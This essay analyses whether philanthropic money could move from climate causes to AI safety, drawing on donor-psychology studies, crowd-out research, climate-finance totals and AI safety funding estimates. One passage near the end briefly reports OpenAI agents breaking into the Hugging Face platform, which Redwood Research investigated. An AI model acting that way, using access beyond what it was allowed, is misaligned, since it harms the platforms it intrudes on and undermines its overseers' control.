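Foundations do change which causes they fund. Inside Philanthropy describes changes of strategy as "not uncommon", and MacArthur alone has closed or begun to close 17 areas of work since 2014. But none of the large funders described here has demonstrably moved money from climate to preventing AI catastrophes. Founders Pledge supports both, but through separate funds for climate donors and catastrophic-risk donors. The OpenAI Foundation, described in the Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), has a much larger budget for AI, but its wealth comes from a stake in OpenAI and it never had a climate programme.

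A handful of cases can't establish how rare the move is. They are nearly all American, and they are famous enough for journalists to write about. A family foundation with one living donor and two staff could have switched from climate to AI safety without announcing it, and such donors have the most freedom to switch. There seems to be no systematic dataset of foundations' changes of programme. A useful one would track each funder's grants by subject for at least ten years, to cover a full cycle, and would separate AI safety from other work on AI. Even then, it would show only that climate grants fell as AI safety grants rose. To find out whether one replaced the other, someone would have to ask the trustees what they would have done otherwise.

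Stasch, Walker and Gerken each set a new course within about two years of becoming president. Stasch's and Walker's plans each lasted about a decade, while Gerken's has only just been announced. Between such changes, a programme officer who becomes worried about AI can adjust a few grants but can't do much about the budget. Starting in a new field also takes preparation. Palfrey expected MacArthur's new work to require expertise the foundation didn't have and organisations it hadn't funded before. For AI safety, this means hiring from a small field where AI companies are also recruiting.

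Now is an unusually good time to approach the MacArthur and Ford foundations about AI safety. MacArthur says that more programmes will follow the three it has started, and its board hasn't chosen them yet. Ford will write the strategies for its seven areas during 2027. The global cooperation strategy is the most likely opening, because Ford names AI alongside climate change as a problem that countries can't solve alone. A proposal on international rules for advanced AI could qualify if it also gave poorer countries a say, which is one of Ford's aims for that area. By 2028 the strategies should be in place, and at least half of Ford's grant budget will go to commitments of three to five years.

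## Whether individual donors move between causes

Individual donors are nearly always legally free to switch causes, though they may not want to. Someone who gives $50 a month to a climate charity, for example, can cancel the payment today and start another to an AI safety group without anyone's permission.

Donations could shift from climate to AI safety in two ways. Donors might switch deliberately after hearing that AI safety does more good. Or a successful appeal for AI safety might draw money that people would otherwise have given to climate charities, even if they never compare the two causes. Psychologists have studied deliberate switching, mostly with hypothetical donations, while economists have used records of real donations to study whether an appeal for one cause reduces giving to others.

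### What donors do with evidence about effectiveness

In *Impediments to effective altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) report five studies of how people choose charities. They first asked 126 volunteers at an American university to rate, from 1 to 7, how far various decisions should rest on personal taste rather than objective measures. Choosing a charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74) and well above choosing an investment (3.74) or a medical treatment (3.42). Only choosing a piece of art scored higher, at 5.68.

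Another study suggests that knowing which charity does more good may not be enough to make donors switch. Berman and colleagues told 404 people about Mary, who was choosing between two charities. For $100, one would feed five African children for a month, and the other would give a homeless person in her own community two hours of job training. Some participants read that Mary felt an emotional connection to local communities. These participants rated the charities on a 7-point scale, where 7 meant definitely the African one. On average, they thought the African charity would do more good (4.55) but leaned towards the local one when asked where Mary should give (3.00), a gap of 0.72 standard deviations.

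Still, the greatest-good rating of 4.55 is only just above the midpoint of the scale. Other participants, who read that Mary felt connected to poor countries, gave a rating of 5.59, although the facts about the two charities were the same. Mary's feelings seem to have influenced what people thought about effectiveness as well as what they advised. A committed climate donor who hears that AI safety does more good may likewise doubt the comparison before having to choose between doing the most good and supporting the cause they feel attached to.

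In the third study, Berman and colleagues asked 401 people to imagine that they had $250 to either donate or invest. Each person saw 18 options in six categories, including food, cancer and alternative energy, with effectiveness ratings between 70 and 100. Half of the investors (50.3%) chose the top-rated option, but only 32.2% of the donors did. Donors gave more weight to their own preferences than investors did. They didn't distrust the ratings, since they thought charities were slightly easier to rate objectively than investors thought stocks were.

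Even so, someone choosing at random would have picked the best of 18 options about 6% of the time, so the ratings clearly influenced many donors. They had less influence when donors started from a cause. In a follow-up with 224 people that sorted the list by category, only 22.0% of donors chose the top-rated option, compared with 51.3% of investors. Real donors often start from a cause too, as they do when choosing between Founders Pledge's separate funds.

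Participants were more willing to follow the ratings when the options served similar causes. Climate donors should therefore be easier to move from tree planting to the Clean Air Task Force than from either to AI safety. Participants were also more likely to choose the best option when the options differed more in effectiveness, with odds about 50% higher when the ratings ran from 0 to 100 instead of 75 to 100. This might encourage people who believe that AI safety does hundreds of times as much good per dollar, but they can only offer donors an argument for that belief because they have no trusted rating.

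Responsibility for other people's money also made a difference. Berman and colleagues asked 419 people in Britain to choose which department of a research centre to fund: arthritis (rated 92), heart disease (86) or cancer (74). Some imagined being donors and others imagined being the centre's president. The presidents' odds of choosing a higher-rated department were about 2.2 times those of the donors. Without ratings, the two groups chose alike, so the role seems to have made people take the evidence more seriously. In a further study, 227 people judged a man who funded the lowest-rated department much more harshly if he was the president than if he was a donor.

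This suggests that a foundation's programme officer would take a comparison between causes more seriously than a private donor would. But programme officers usually have a mandate and a budget for one field, and the imaginary president also had to keep the money within medical research. Individual donors are freer to change causes, but they feel less obliged to do so.

### From imaginary choices to real switching

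Nearly all these choices were hypothetical, and none involved an AI safety charity. Berman and colleagues plausibly predict that attachment matters even more in real life, because real appeals are more vivid than a list of invented names. The participants also had no history with the charities. Someone who has given to a climate group for ten years, and perhaps marched with it, has more to give up by switching. The 32.2% is therefore not an estimate of the share of climate donors who would move to AI safety if they saw a good enough argument.

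Telling people which charities work best made some difference in Berman and colleagues' experiments. *The many obstacles to effective giving*, by Lucius Caviola and co-authors, points out that it should make no difference if preferences fully explained ineffective giving. A reasonable reading is that a minority of donors will follow evidence across causes and a larger group will follow it within the cause they already support.

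Pressing the others to switch could backfire. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The “Warm Glow” of Giving May Overshadow Doing the Greatest Good*, Berman said that people find it motivating to choose causes that are personal to them, and that taking this away may reduce donations. Suppose a campaign reaches 100 climate donors who each give $1,000 a year. Five switch to AI safety and another five, put off by the comparison, stop giving. AI safety gains $5,000 and climate loses $10,000. The campaign would still be worthwhile if AI safety did more than twice as much good per dollar as climate, but counting only the five who switched would miss half of climate's loss.

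Effective altruists have the best-documented record of changing causes. In the movement's 2019 survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, roughly four in ten respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining. The largest shift was from global poverty to the long-term future, which includes AI risk. That is far more switching than one would expect from Berman and colleagues' participants, and it shows that arguments can persuade people to change cause.

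The survey of effective altruists is weak evidence of how climate donors in general would behave. Effective altruists have joined a movement that encourages people to compare causes and switch to the best one, and their friends in it will approve if they do. People who disliked being asked to change cause may have left before the survey, or never joined. Most of the recorded switches were also from global poverty, so the results don't show how many people gave up climate work or donations for AI. A better study would recruit regular donors to ordinary climate charities, show some of them the case for AI safety, and track everyone's actual donations for several years.

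### Whether a successful appeal takes money from other charities

In 2014 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, criticised the ice bucket challenge, in which people tipped iced water over themselves to raise money for research on a nerve disease. He argued that viral fundraising takes donations from other charities because people are willing to give only so much. If he was right, a viral appeal for AI safety would take money from climate charities even if no donor came to think climate mattered less. Otherwise, AI safety could raise more from the public without reducing climate giving.

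Whether donors move between causes is hard to test because a charity's own accounts show only what it raised. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) studied donations after deadly tornadoes, which strike unpredictably and so create a sudden need unrelated to how generous people already felt. They combined the paths of the 327 tornadoes that killed someone in the United States between 2002 and 2017 with tax records of donations to charities of every kind. They then looked at people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, and so had probably not suffered damage.

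These people's total giving rose by $2.21 million for each death, with a standard error of $1.09 million, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $0.1 million to $4.3 million. The total would not have risen if donors had only divided a fixed sum differently, but the rise doesn't rule out some substitution. For example, if tornado victims received $3 million and total giving rose by $2.2 million, other causes would have lost $0.8 million.

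Deryugina and Marx checked the accounts of charities near the donors and found no loss of donations. An earlier version of their paper, which had a lower estimate of the rise in giving, ruled out a substitution rate above 16%. Neither version could test for losses among charities in other states, so a climate group in Washington could have lost donations from Alabama without affecting the result. The tax records also cover only the roughly 30% of households that itemise their deductions, though these households make about 84% of individual donations.

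Records of gifts to particular charities are more direct evidence. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) draws on five years of anonymous records from accounts that people in Britain use only for charitable giving. The records cover 107,559 donors and 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities. The paper examines giving after six national appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for 13 large aid charities.

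In the first five weeks after an appeal, weekly donations to the committee and its members were 381% above normal. Donations to all other charities also rose, by 10%, then dropped below normal in the following weeks. Over 20 weeks, the rise and fall in donations to other charities cancelled out, and total giving was almost 7% above normal. Scharf and colleagues could reject the idea that all the disaster money had come from other charities. They called the concern that MacAskill and others had raised "exaggerated". They also found no later drop in gifts to other charities after the big annual telethons.

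Donations to one group, health charities, did fall, to 5% below normal over the 20 weeks. Averages across thousands of charities can hide such losses, and an AI safety appeal might hurt one type of charity even if total giving rose. The same records show no clear effect in either direction on donations to environmental charities.

### Why charities can compete even when total giving rises

Scharf and colleagues explain their results with a model of "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving. Let P be the average amount a donor has to give for one unit of warm glow. An appeal lowers P, because a gift to people on the evening news feels more worthwhile. In the one-period version of their model,

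gifts to other charities ∝ P^(σ − γ)

total gifts ∝ P^(1 − γ)

where σ measures how readily the warm glow from one charity replaces that from another, and γ, which is greater than 1, measures how strongly people respond when warm glow gets cheaper.

Suppose γ = 2 and an appeal lowers P by 10%. Total giving rises by about 11%. Gifts to other charities rise by about 5% if σ = 1.5, but fall by 10% if σ = 3. They fall only when substitution between charities (σ) is stronger than the general increase in giving (γ). Charities may therefore be competing even when gifts to the others hold steady, because the appeal may bring in enough new giving to offset the gifts it diverts.

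Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm concluded this from the timing of the donations. In the published version (2022), they write that the pattern is possible only if warm glow is substitutable between charities as well as over time. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Sarah Smith gave a simpler explanation, that a disaster appeal reminds people to give in general. The 2017 paper had rejected this explanation because people who ignored the disaster appeals did not give more to other charities either. The explanation matters for AI safety because a dull appeal that brought in few new gifts, but attracted the same people as climate charities, could take more from those charities than a spectacular one.

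Other studies have found more direct evidence that charities compete for donations. Adena and Hager (2025), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, randomly chose which of almost 8,000 German postal areas would see Facebook videos for Save the Children. Giving to Save the Children rose during the campaign and for five weeks afterwards, but similar charities lost some donations. This design is stronger than comparing giving before and after an appeal, and an AI safety charity could more easily afford online advertisements than a national broadcast. If donations move mainly between similar charities, though, an AI safety campaign would probably draw first from groups working on pandemics or nuclear war.

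Charities may also compete with political causes for donations. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, by Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, found that in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% while political donations fell by 18.8%. This matters for both climate and AI safety, since people who want new laws can give to a campaign group or to a candidate. But donations that seem lost over six weeks may only be delayed. If Scharf and colleagues had ended their study at five weeks, they would have concluded that disaster appeals benefit all other charities.

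### From disasters to lasting commitments

A gift after a disaster is usually a single payment, made while the victims are in the news. Work on climate or AI safety needs money for years, and AI safety donors are paying to prevent something that hasn't happened. The British data cover extra gifts made within a few months, so they can't show what happens when someone gives monthly to a new cause for a decade. The telethons last only one night, but they are a slightly better guide because they raise money for continuing problems.

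There is some reason to expect more competition between causes over the long run. Deryugina and Marx note that American giving has stayed a fairly constant share of income over time, despite new charities and appeals. If each successful appeal had permanently added to total giving, the share would probably have risen. It could also have stayed level for other reasons, such as people giving less through churches while they took up new causes.

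Some donors fix their total on purpose. Members of Giving What We Can typically pledge a tenth of their income, and a member who gives exactly that much can give more to AI safety only by giving less to something else. Mental accounting could have the same effect on people without a pledge who feel they have "done their giving" for the year. MacAskill's assumption may therefore be right about many of the people most likely to fund AI safety, even if it is wrong about the public. The money these donors give to AI safety will come from whatever they funded before, which is as likely to be malaria nets as climate work.

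A public appeal for AI safety probably wouldn't take much money from climate charities in the months after it. That should reassure climate charities, but it also makes competing for ordinary donors a poor way to redirect climate money. If an AI safety charity raised $10 million from the public, most of it might be money that the donors would otherwise have spent on themselves.

### Whether worry about AI crowds out other worries

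Critics of AI safety often say that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions or lost jobs. Climate campaigners might reasonably fear that it distracts people from climate change too. These concerns are about attention, which can shift even if donors don't move any money.

According to a hypothesis in psychology called the finite pool of worry, which Elke Weber and others have applied to climate change, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more afraid of one thing they become less afraid of others. Someone who has just lost a job, for example, may worry less about rising sea levels.

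The pandemic provided a test, because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed people in Britain in 2019 and again in June 2020 and found that concern about climate change had not declined. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) measured worry and attention separately. As people posted more about COVID-19 on Twitter, they posted less about climate change, but people who worried more about the virus did not worry less about the climate. Attention therefore seems to be more limited than worry.

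In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because reading a few headlines in a survey doesn't take time away from reading about other things. The experiments also compared worries about AI only with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about climate.

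Scott Alexander had reached a similar view with a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, replying to readers who had tried to defend the economist Daron Acemoglu's criticism of long-term AI fears. Alexander observed that, outside AI, people rarely argue that worrying about one problem distracts from another. Nobody tells campaigners against nuclear war to worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead, he noted, or says that pandemic preparedness distracts from pneumonia.

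Alexander suggests that concern about one problem can increase concern about another, reduce it, or leave it unchanged. Concern about police brutality probably increases concern about police who fake evidence, because both make people trust the police less. Concern about obstruction in Congress has little effect on concern about new COVID variants. In theory, one concern could reduce another, but Alexander couldn't think of a convincing example, and he found it suspicious that present and future AI risks should be the only such pair.

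The argument is a good reason to ask critics for evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter. As Alexander suggests, people may avoid attacking other good causes out of politeness, even when those causes compete with their own. Front-page space and parliamentary debate time are limited, so climate campaigners could lose some of both to AI while the public stayed just as worried about the climate.

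### Why money works differently from attention

People can worry about two causes at once, but they can't give the same $100 to both. Alexander accepts that the trade-off argument makes more sense for money, provided one funder is choosing between the two uses. For example, a charity with a disability budget has to divide it between research into cures and support for disabled people. Causes with different funders don't compete in this way.

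He argued that critics who wanted to defund work on long-term AI risk misunderstood who was paying for it. Much of the money came from people and funds trying to prevent human extinction. If they stopped funding AI work, he expected them to turn to preventing nuclear war or pandemics, not to algorithmic bias. Someone who wanted more money for workers displaced by AI would do better to approach people who already fund work on unemployment.

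Alexander wrote that there was no general "Center For AI" whose budget critics could redirect from one kind of AI risk to the other. Humanity AI, the foundations' $500 million effort, now comes fairly close. Unless its members raised the total, they could spend more on testing dangerous models only by spending less on education, labour or the arts. Present and future harms therefore compete for money within a budget like this, even if they hardly compete in people's minds.

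If individual donors stopped giving to climate charities, where their money went next would depend on why they had been giving. Someone who gives to protect a local coastline will probably look for another environmental charity. A donor worried about a small chance that extreme warming could ruin civilisation already has a reason to care about other catastrophes, and is a much better prospect for an AI safety charity. Nobody seems to have counted how many climate donors give for this second reason.

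## How much climate money could move, and where new AI safety money comes from

According to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), global climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024 and probably reached about $2.06 trillion in 2025. By a rough calculation using the three conditions for redirection, only $1 million to $160 million a year could move to AI safety. Even the top of that range is much less than AI safety's existing funders expect to add to their own giving in 2026.

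### What the $2 trillion consists of

About three-fifths of the 2024 total was private investment. Banks and other commercial lenders put in $572 billion, companies $327 billion and households $333 billion. They all expected something in return, such as interest on a loan or a house warmed by a heat pump. If clean energy no longer appealed to them, they would invest in or buy something else.

Public bodies supplied another $752 billion, but only $140 billion came directly from governments. The other $612 billion came almost entirely from development banks and state-owned banks and companies, which mostly lend or invest. An institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities has little to repay a loan with, so it needs grants. Abraham and colleagues count only $134 billion in grants from all sources.

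Philanthropy is so small in this tally that it is grouped with export credit agencies and institutional investors in a $24 billion category called "other". ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) counts gifts directly and estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 to cut emissions, about 2.1% of all giving worldwide. In the Packard Foundation's *In conversation*, Helen Mountford of ClimateWorks puts foundations' share at $6 billion and says that giving seems to have held steady or risen in 2025. These figures leave out gifts for climate adaptation, which ClimateWorks (2025) tracks separately.

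### An estimate of the money that could move

For each source, let M be the annual amount and l the share that someone may lawfully move. Let w be the share of that money which its holders would take out of climate work in a given year, and a the share of the withdrawn money that would reach AI safety. Then

money redirected = M × l × w × a

The amounts in the table are for 2024. The philanthropy figure, about $15 billion, is the midpoint of ClimateWorks' range. All the percentages are unsourced assumptions chosen for this calculation.

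| Source | M | l | w | a | Redirected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, companies and households | $1,232 billion | 100% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.1% | $0–1.2 million |
| Development banks, state-owned banks and companies | $612 billion | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–1% | $0–0.6 million |
| Governments | $140 billion | 20–60% | 2–10% | 0.01–1% | $0.06–84 million |
| Foundations | $6 billion | 25–50% | 2–10% | 1–10% | $0.3–30 million |
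| Individual donors | $9 billion | 100% | 1–5% | 1–10% | $0.9–45 million |
| Total | | | | | $1.3–161 million |

The range for the share of climate money that governments could lawfully redirect is wide because contracts tightly restrict some of the money, while many earmarks are loose. For foundations, the lower figure assumes that grants last four years, so a quarter of the budget comes up for renewal each year. Individual donors can send their next gift anywhere.

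The share of redirected climate money that would reach AI safety is the hardest assumption to choose. If climate gifts are 2.1% of world giving, the world gives about $700 billion a year, and less than 0.1% of that went to AI safety in 2025. Even the low assumption of 1% therefore means that donors who leave climate would give AI safety more than ten times the share that donors in general give it. That seems reasonable, since some of them already worry about global risks, but 10% is generous. For governments, 1% would be a sharp break with the past, because they have mostly spent redirected climate money on things like energy bills and public debt.

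The share reaching AI safety also has the largest effect on the total. Using the low figures for the lawful share alone reduces the high total from $161 million to $89 million. Using them for willingness alone reduces it to $32 million, and for the share reaching AI safety alone, to $8 million. About half of the high total depends on one guess, that governments would give AI safety 1% of the climate money they withdrew. A campaigner who wanted to raise the total would therefore gain more from influencing where withdrawn money goes than from loosening earmarks.

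The true figure is unlikely to be near either end of the range, because every assumption would have to be at its extreme at once. Transfers would also come in large, irregular amounts. An anonymous donor gave $60 million to Founders Pledge's climate fund in 2026, and redirecting one gift of that size to AI safety could exceed the high estimate for all individual donors.

### How this compares with AI safety's own funding

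*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the EA Forum, lists the field's philanthropic funders. Its entries add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Many entries are best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. The largest entry is Coefficient Giving, at $400 million for 2025. Coefficient's own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure of $351 million, but both sources put its expected 2026 giving at about $1 billion or more.

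The high estimate of redirected climate money equals 29% of what AI safety received in 2025 and 9% of what it may receive in 2026. The increase, about $1.2 billion, is more than seven times the high estimate. Most of the increase comes from funders that already supported AI safety.

The 20-to-1 ratio of climate to AI safety philanthropy that Coefficient published in October 2025 is also out of date. On these counts, if climate giving stayed at its 2024 level, it was 21 to 33 times AI safety giving in 2025 and would be 7 to 10 times AI safety giving in 2026. The published ratio may therefore have halved within about a year, without any climate donor switching to AI safety.

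Small shifts would still matter much more to AI safety than to climate. One per cent of climate philanthropy is about $150 million, which would have added 27% to AI safety's 2025 funding and would add 8% in 2026. Climate charities might hardly notice the loss, because foundation giving to cut emissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, and at that pace it grows by 1% in about three weeks. The $6.7 billion gap between ClimateWorks' low and high estimates is nearly four times what AI safety funders expect to give this year.

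The climate funders most open to arguments about effectiveness control a much smaller pool of money. Founders Pledge spent $40 million from its climate fund in 2025 and planned to spend at least as much in 2026. Moving all of that would add about 2% to AI safety's expected funding for the year and would take money from some of the climate groups that careful donors rate most highly.

### Whether AI safety could absorb the money

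Coefficient's recent grants suggest that AI safety could absorb another $160 million a year. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024, more than doubled that in 2025, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It recently approved a $160 million grant to Resolution, as much as the high estimate for all redirected climate money. Resolution is a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, that researches how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend (alignment).

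Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, had not counted on growing this fast. He warned in March, in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year because staff would be busy helping to start new organisations. He also wrote that by early 2025 technical safety work mainly lacked funding and people, not useful lines of research.

These commitments are for work that isn't finished, though. Redwood Research's latest grant, of more than $70 million, covers two years, and the $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. It is too early to tell whether an organisation as new as Resolution can spend $160 million well.

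Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. At those rates, two to five more grantmakers could place $160 million. Coefficient had extended the application deadline because too few people applied, so even a few grantmakers appear hard to find.

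A commenter who sometimes chooses grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that money had to be held back. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including MATS and METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own. Coefficient replied that good organisations still have funding gaps for several reasons. Some could put more money to good use, but at a lower return than Coefficient wants. Others were waiting for a review, or wanted other funders so that they would depend less on Coefficient.

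That last group would have a special use for climate money. Ten million dollars from a climate foundation would help METR more than the same sum from Coefficient if METR wants a wider range of funders. The foundation would also bring its own grantmakers, which could matter as much as its money. They would have to learn a new field, but the same reply said that Coefficient's generalist posts often suit people straight out of university. (Another commenter pointed out that the examples it gave had all been to Harvard or Oxford.)

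Many people also seem to want to do the research. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its former participants now work full time in AI safety. But the low acceptance rate doesn't show how many rejected applicants would have become good researchers, or who would have supervised them.

Even money that AI safety can absorb may do less good than earlier money did. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is k/R, so if R rises from $0.55 billion to $1.8 billion while k stays the same, that value falls by about two-thirds. Better research tools may have raised k, which would offset part of the fall. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient lowered its funding threshold this year from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. The formula predicts this halving when a budget doubles, but the post is about global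 health, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety.

### What the OpenAI Foundation is likely to spend on safety

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI, gave away only $7.6 million in 2024. According to the Observer, it pledged a combined $25 billion to health and AI resilience in October 2025, and promised in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion that year. That $1 billion also has to cover jobs and community programmes.

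AI resilience is broader than AI safety. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, and its biosecurity work includes natural outbreaks as well as AI-enabled ones. *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a guess of $250 million for the programme's 2026 spending, extrapolated from $130 million of grants announced so far. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $60 million. Including all the biosecurity and cybersecurity work would raise the figure to about $190 million. The equal split is an assumption, but $60–190 million is a more realistic estimate of the safety money than the whole $1 billion, let alone the $25 billion.

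Large sums are already earmarked for other programmes. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba), the head of the resilience programme mentions a first $100 million for life sciences. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) lists a further $50 million for a fund that supports community groups.

Some of the foundation's money goes to climate-related work. In September it announced $60 million over three years to give 100 million small farmers in Asia and East Africa better weather and crop-disease forecasts. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) presents this partly as a response to climate change, which makes the weather harder to predict. Six organisations will share the money, which comes from the civil society programme, not AI resilience. The grants average $20 million a year, far more than the low estimate of climate money moving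 to AI safety.

### How much of the new AI wealth could reach AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation is part of a larger pool of charitable money. In May 2026, Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, predicted about $37 billion a year of new giving from AI wealth. Her calculation has three parts:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company then worth $850 billion comes to about $220 billion.
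- Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. If they own 13% of a company worth $900 billion, that is about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees, whose donations the company matches, add about $60 billion.

The total is $370 billion, and Ransohoff assumes its holders will want to spend 10% a year. If company valuations doubled and the rate rose to 15%, she thinks annual spending could be closer to $100 billion.

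Berger finds the basic arithmetic reasonable in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July. He puts the assets at perhaps $400 billion and calls 10% "not a crazy assumption", but he thinks both numbers are highly uncertain because they depend on two volatile companies. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, is more doubtful about the 10%. He says even wealthy people have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year during past waves of new wealth.

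They also disagree about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. Reich worries that newly rich Anthropic employees will leave their money there for years, since the law sets no minimum payout. Berger replies that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average, well above Ransohoff's 10%. Reich answers that some accounts can pay out almost nothing even when the average is high. Neither has payout figures for AI employees.

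Judging by the OpenAI Foundation's plans, $37 billion looks far too high for the next year or two. At Ransohoff's 10%, the foundation would spend $22 billion a year, but its target for 2026 is at least $1 billion, which is less than half a percent of its stake. It is still hiring staff and can't easily sell shares in an unlisted company, so its spending will probably rise. Berger expects it to become a private foundation, which would normally have to pay out 5% a year, or about $11 billion at the May valuation.

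The next table applies different payout rates to the $370 billion, assuming that 5% of the spending reaches AI safety. That share is slightly below the low end of the range for the OpenAI Foundation.

| Share of assets spent each year | Total giving | AI safety's assumed 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion | $1.85 billion |
| 5%, the usual minimum for private foundations | $18.5 billion | $925 million |
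| 1.5%, Reich's higher figure | $5.6 billion | $280 million |
| 1%, Reich's lower figure | $3.7 billion | $185 million |

Even the last row exceeds the high estimate for redirected climate money. The 5% could be too high, because AI donors could give to many other causes. Berger suggests, for instance, that the new money could replace the roughly $40 billion a year that the United States cut from foreign aid. Coefficient, which has a long record on AI, is giving about half of its $2 billion this year to GiveWell's global health charities.

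Unlike climate money, funding from AI wealth depends on AI companies' valuations. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if those valuations fall, the budget for checking AI companies will fall too. The projected $40 billion a year also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic completing their planned stock-market listings.

Depending on AI companies for money could also make it harder to criticise them. Redwood Research helped investigate when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Redwood is funded largely by Coefficient, which gets most of its money from a Facebook fortune. Redwood's findings would have been easier to dismiss if the OpenAI Foundation had funded it. Climate philanthropists mostly don't hold their wealth in AI companies, so a modest sum from them could help more than its size suggests,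 particularly for groups that investigate those companies.

### Who could authorise each move

The table sets out who would have to agree to each kind of transfer, and when they are most likely to consider it.

| Money | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Government climate budgets | Legislatures, usually on a proposal from the finance ministry | Annual budgets, and the current negotiations over the EU's 2028–2034 budget |
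| Development bank lending | The governments that own the bank | When they revise its mandate or provide new capital |
| Foundation climate programmes | Trustees | When a programme ends or a new president arrives, as at MacArthur and Ford now |
| Individual climate gifts | The donor | Before any gift, or when a monthly donation can be cancelled |
| OpenAI Foundation grants | Its board | While it is still designing programmes and hiring their leaders |
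| Anthropic founders' and employees' shares | The shareholders | When they can sell or donate shares, and again when they choose charities |
| Coefficient Giving's AI grants | Usually the grantmaker and one colleague | Throughout the year |

These decisions take very different amounts of time. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. MacArthur announced the end of its climate programme four years in advance, and the EU negotiates its long-term budget for years before spending any of it.

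Anthropic employees who put shares into a donor-advised fund commit the money to charity but not to a cause, so someone who does this in 2026 could still choose between AI safety, malaria nets and climate work in 2030. An AI safety fundraiser with time for only one group of donors should probably approach these employees rather than climate funders, even if most of the employees give nothing for several years.

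## What one donor should decide

A donor who has an uncommitted $10,000 to give this year and cannot move anyone else's money only has to decide whether a climate charity or an AI safety charity would do more good with the $10,000.

### From global totals to particular charities

The gift is less than 0.001% of the $1.8 billion that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, and an even smaller share of climate philanthropy. The donor can therefore treat both totals as fixed and use them only as evidence of how much good an extra dollar would do. Climate philanthropy is roughly 7 to 10 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, so if the two problems were equally large and tractable, an extra dollar would do roughly 7 to 10 times as much good in AI safety as in climate.

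The totals become less useful once the donor has looked at a particular charity. If the charity would use the $10,000 to pay a researcher for a month, and the donor has a fair idea of what the research would accomplish, the field's total budget adds little to an estimate of what the donation would achieve, though it may help explain why nobody has paid for the research yet.

Charities within a cause also differ greatly in effectiveness. *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene, 2021) says the most effective charities are hundreds of times as effective as typical ones. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power law*, an essay on the EA Forum, disputes the idea that some solutions to a problem achieve 100 times more than others for the same effort. Johannes Ackva makes a more modest claim, that the best climate charities are much more than ten times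 as effective as conventional ones, but even that difference would outweigh the funding ratio.

A donor should compare the best charity available in each cause. Suppose the average climate charity does 0.7 units of good per dollar and the average AI safety charity does 5. If the best climate charity is ten times as good as the average one, it does 7 units and beats the average AI safety charity. But if the best AI safety charity is twice as good as the average one, it does 10 units and beats the best climate charity.

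This assumes that the donor can tell which charities are best. That is harder in AI safety, which has no common measure like dollars per tonne. A donor who could find the 7-unit climate charity but had to pick an AI safety charity at random would do better to give to climate.

A donor could get around this by relying on a specialist fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, listed in *AI safety funder bulletin*, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, so $10,000 could cover a whole grant. But the fund is in a transitional period and may pay its grants late.

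### What displacement does to the value of a gift

To allow for displacement, let r be the charity's marginal return, d the share of the gift that displaces other money, and a the return on whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. Then

value per dollar = (1 − d) × r + d × a

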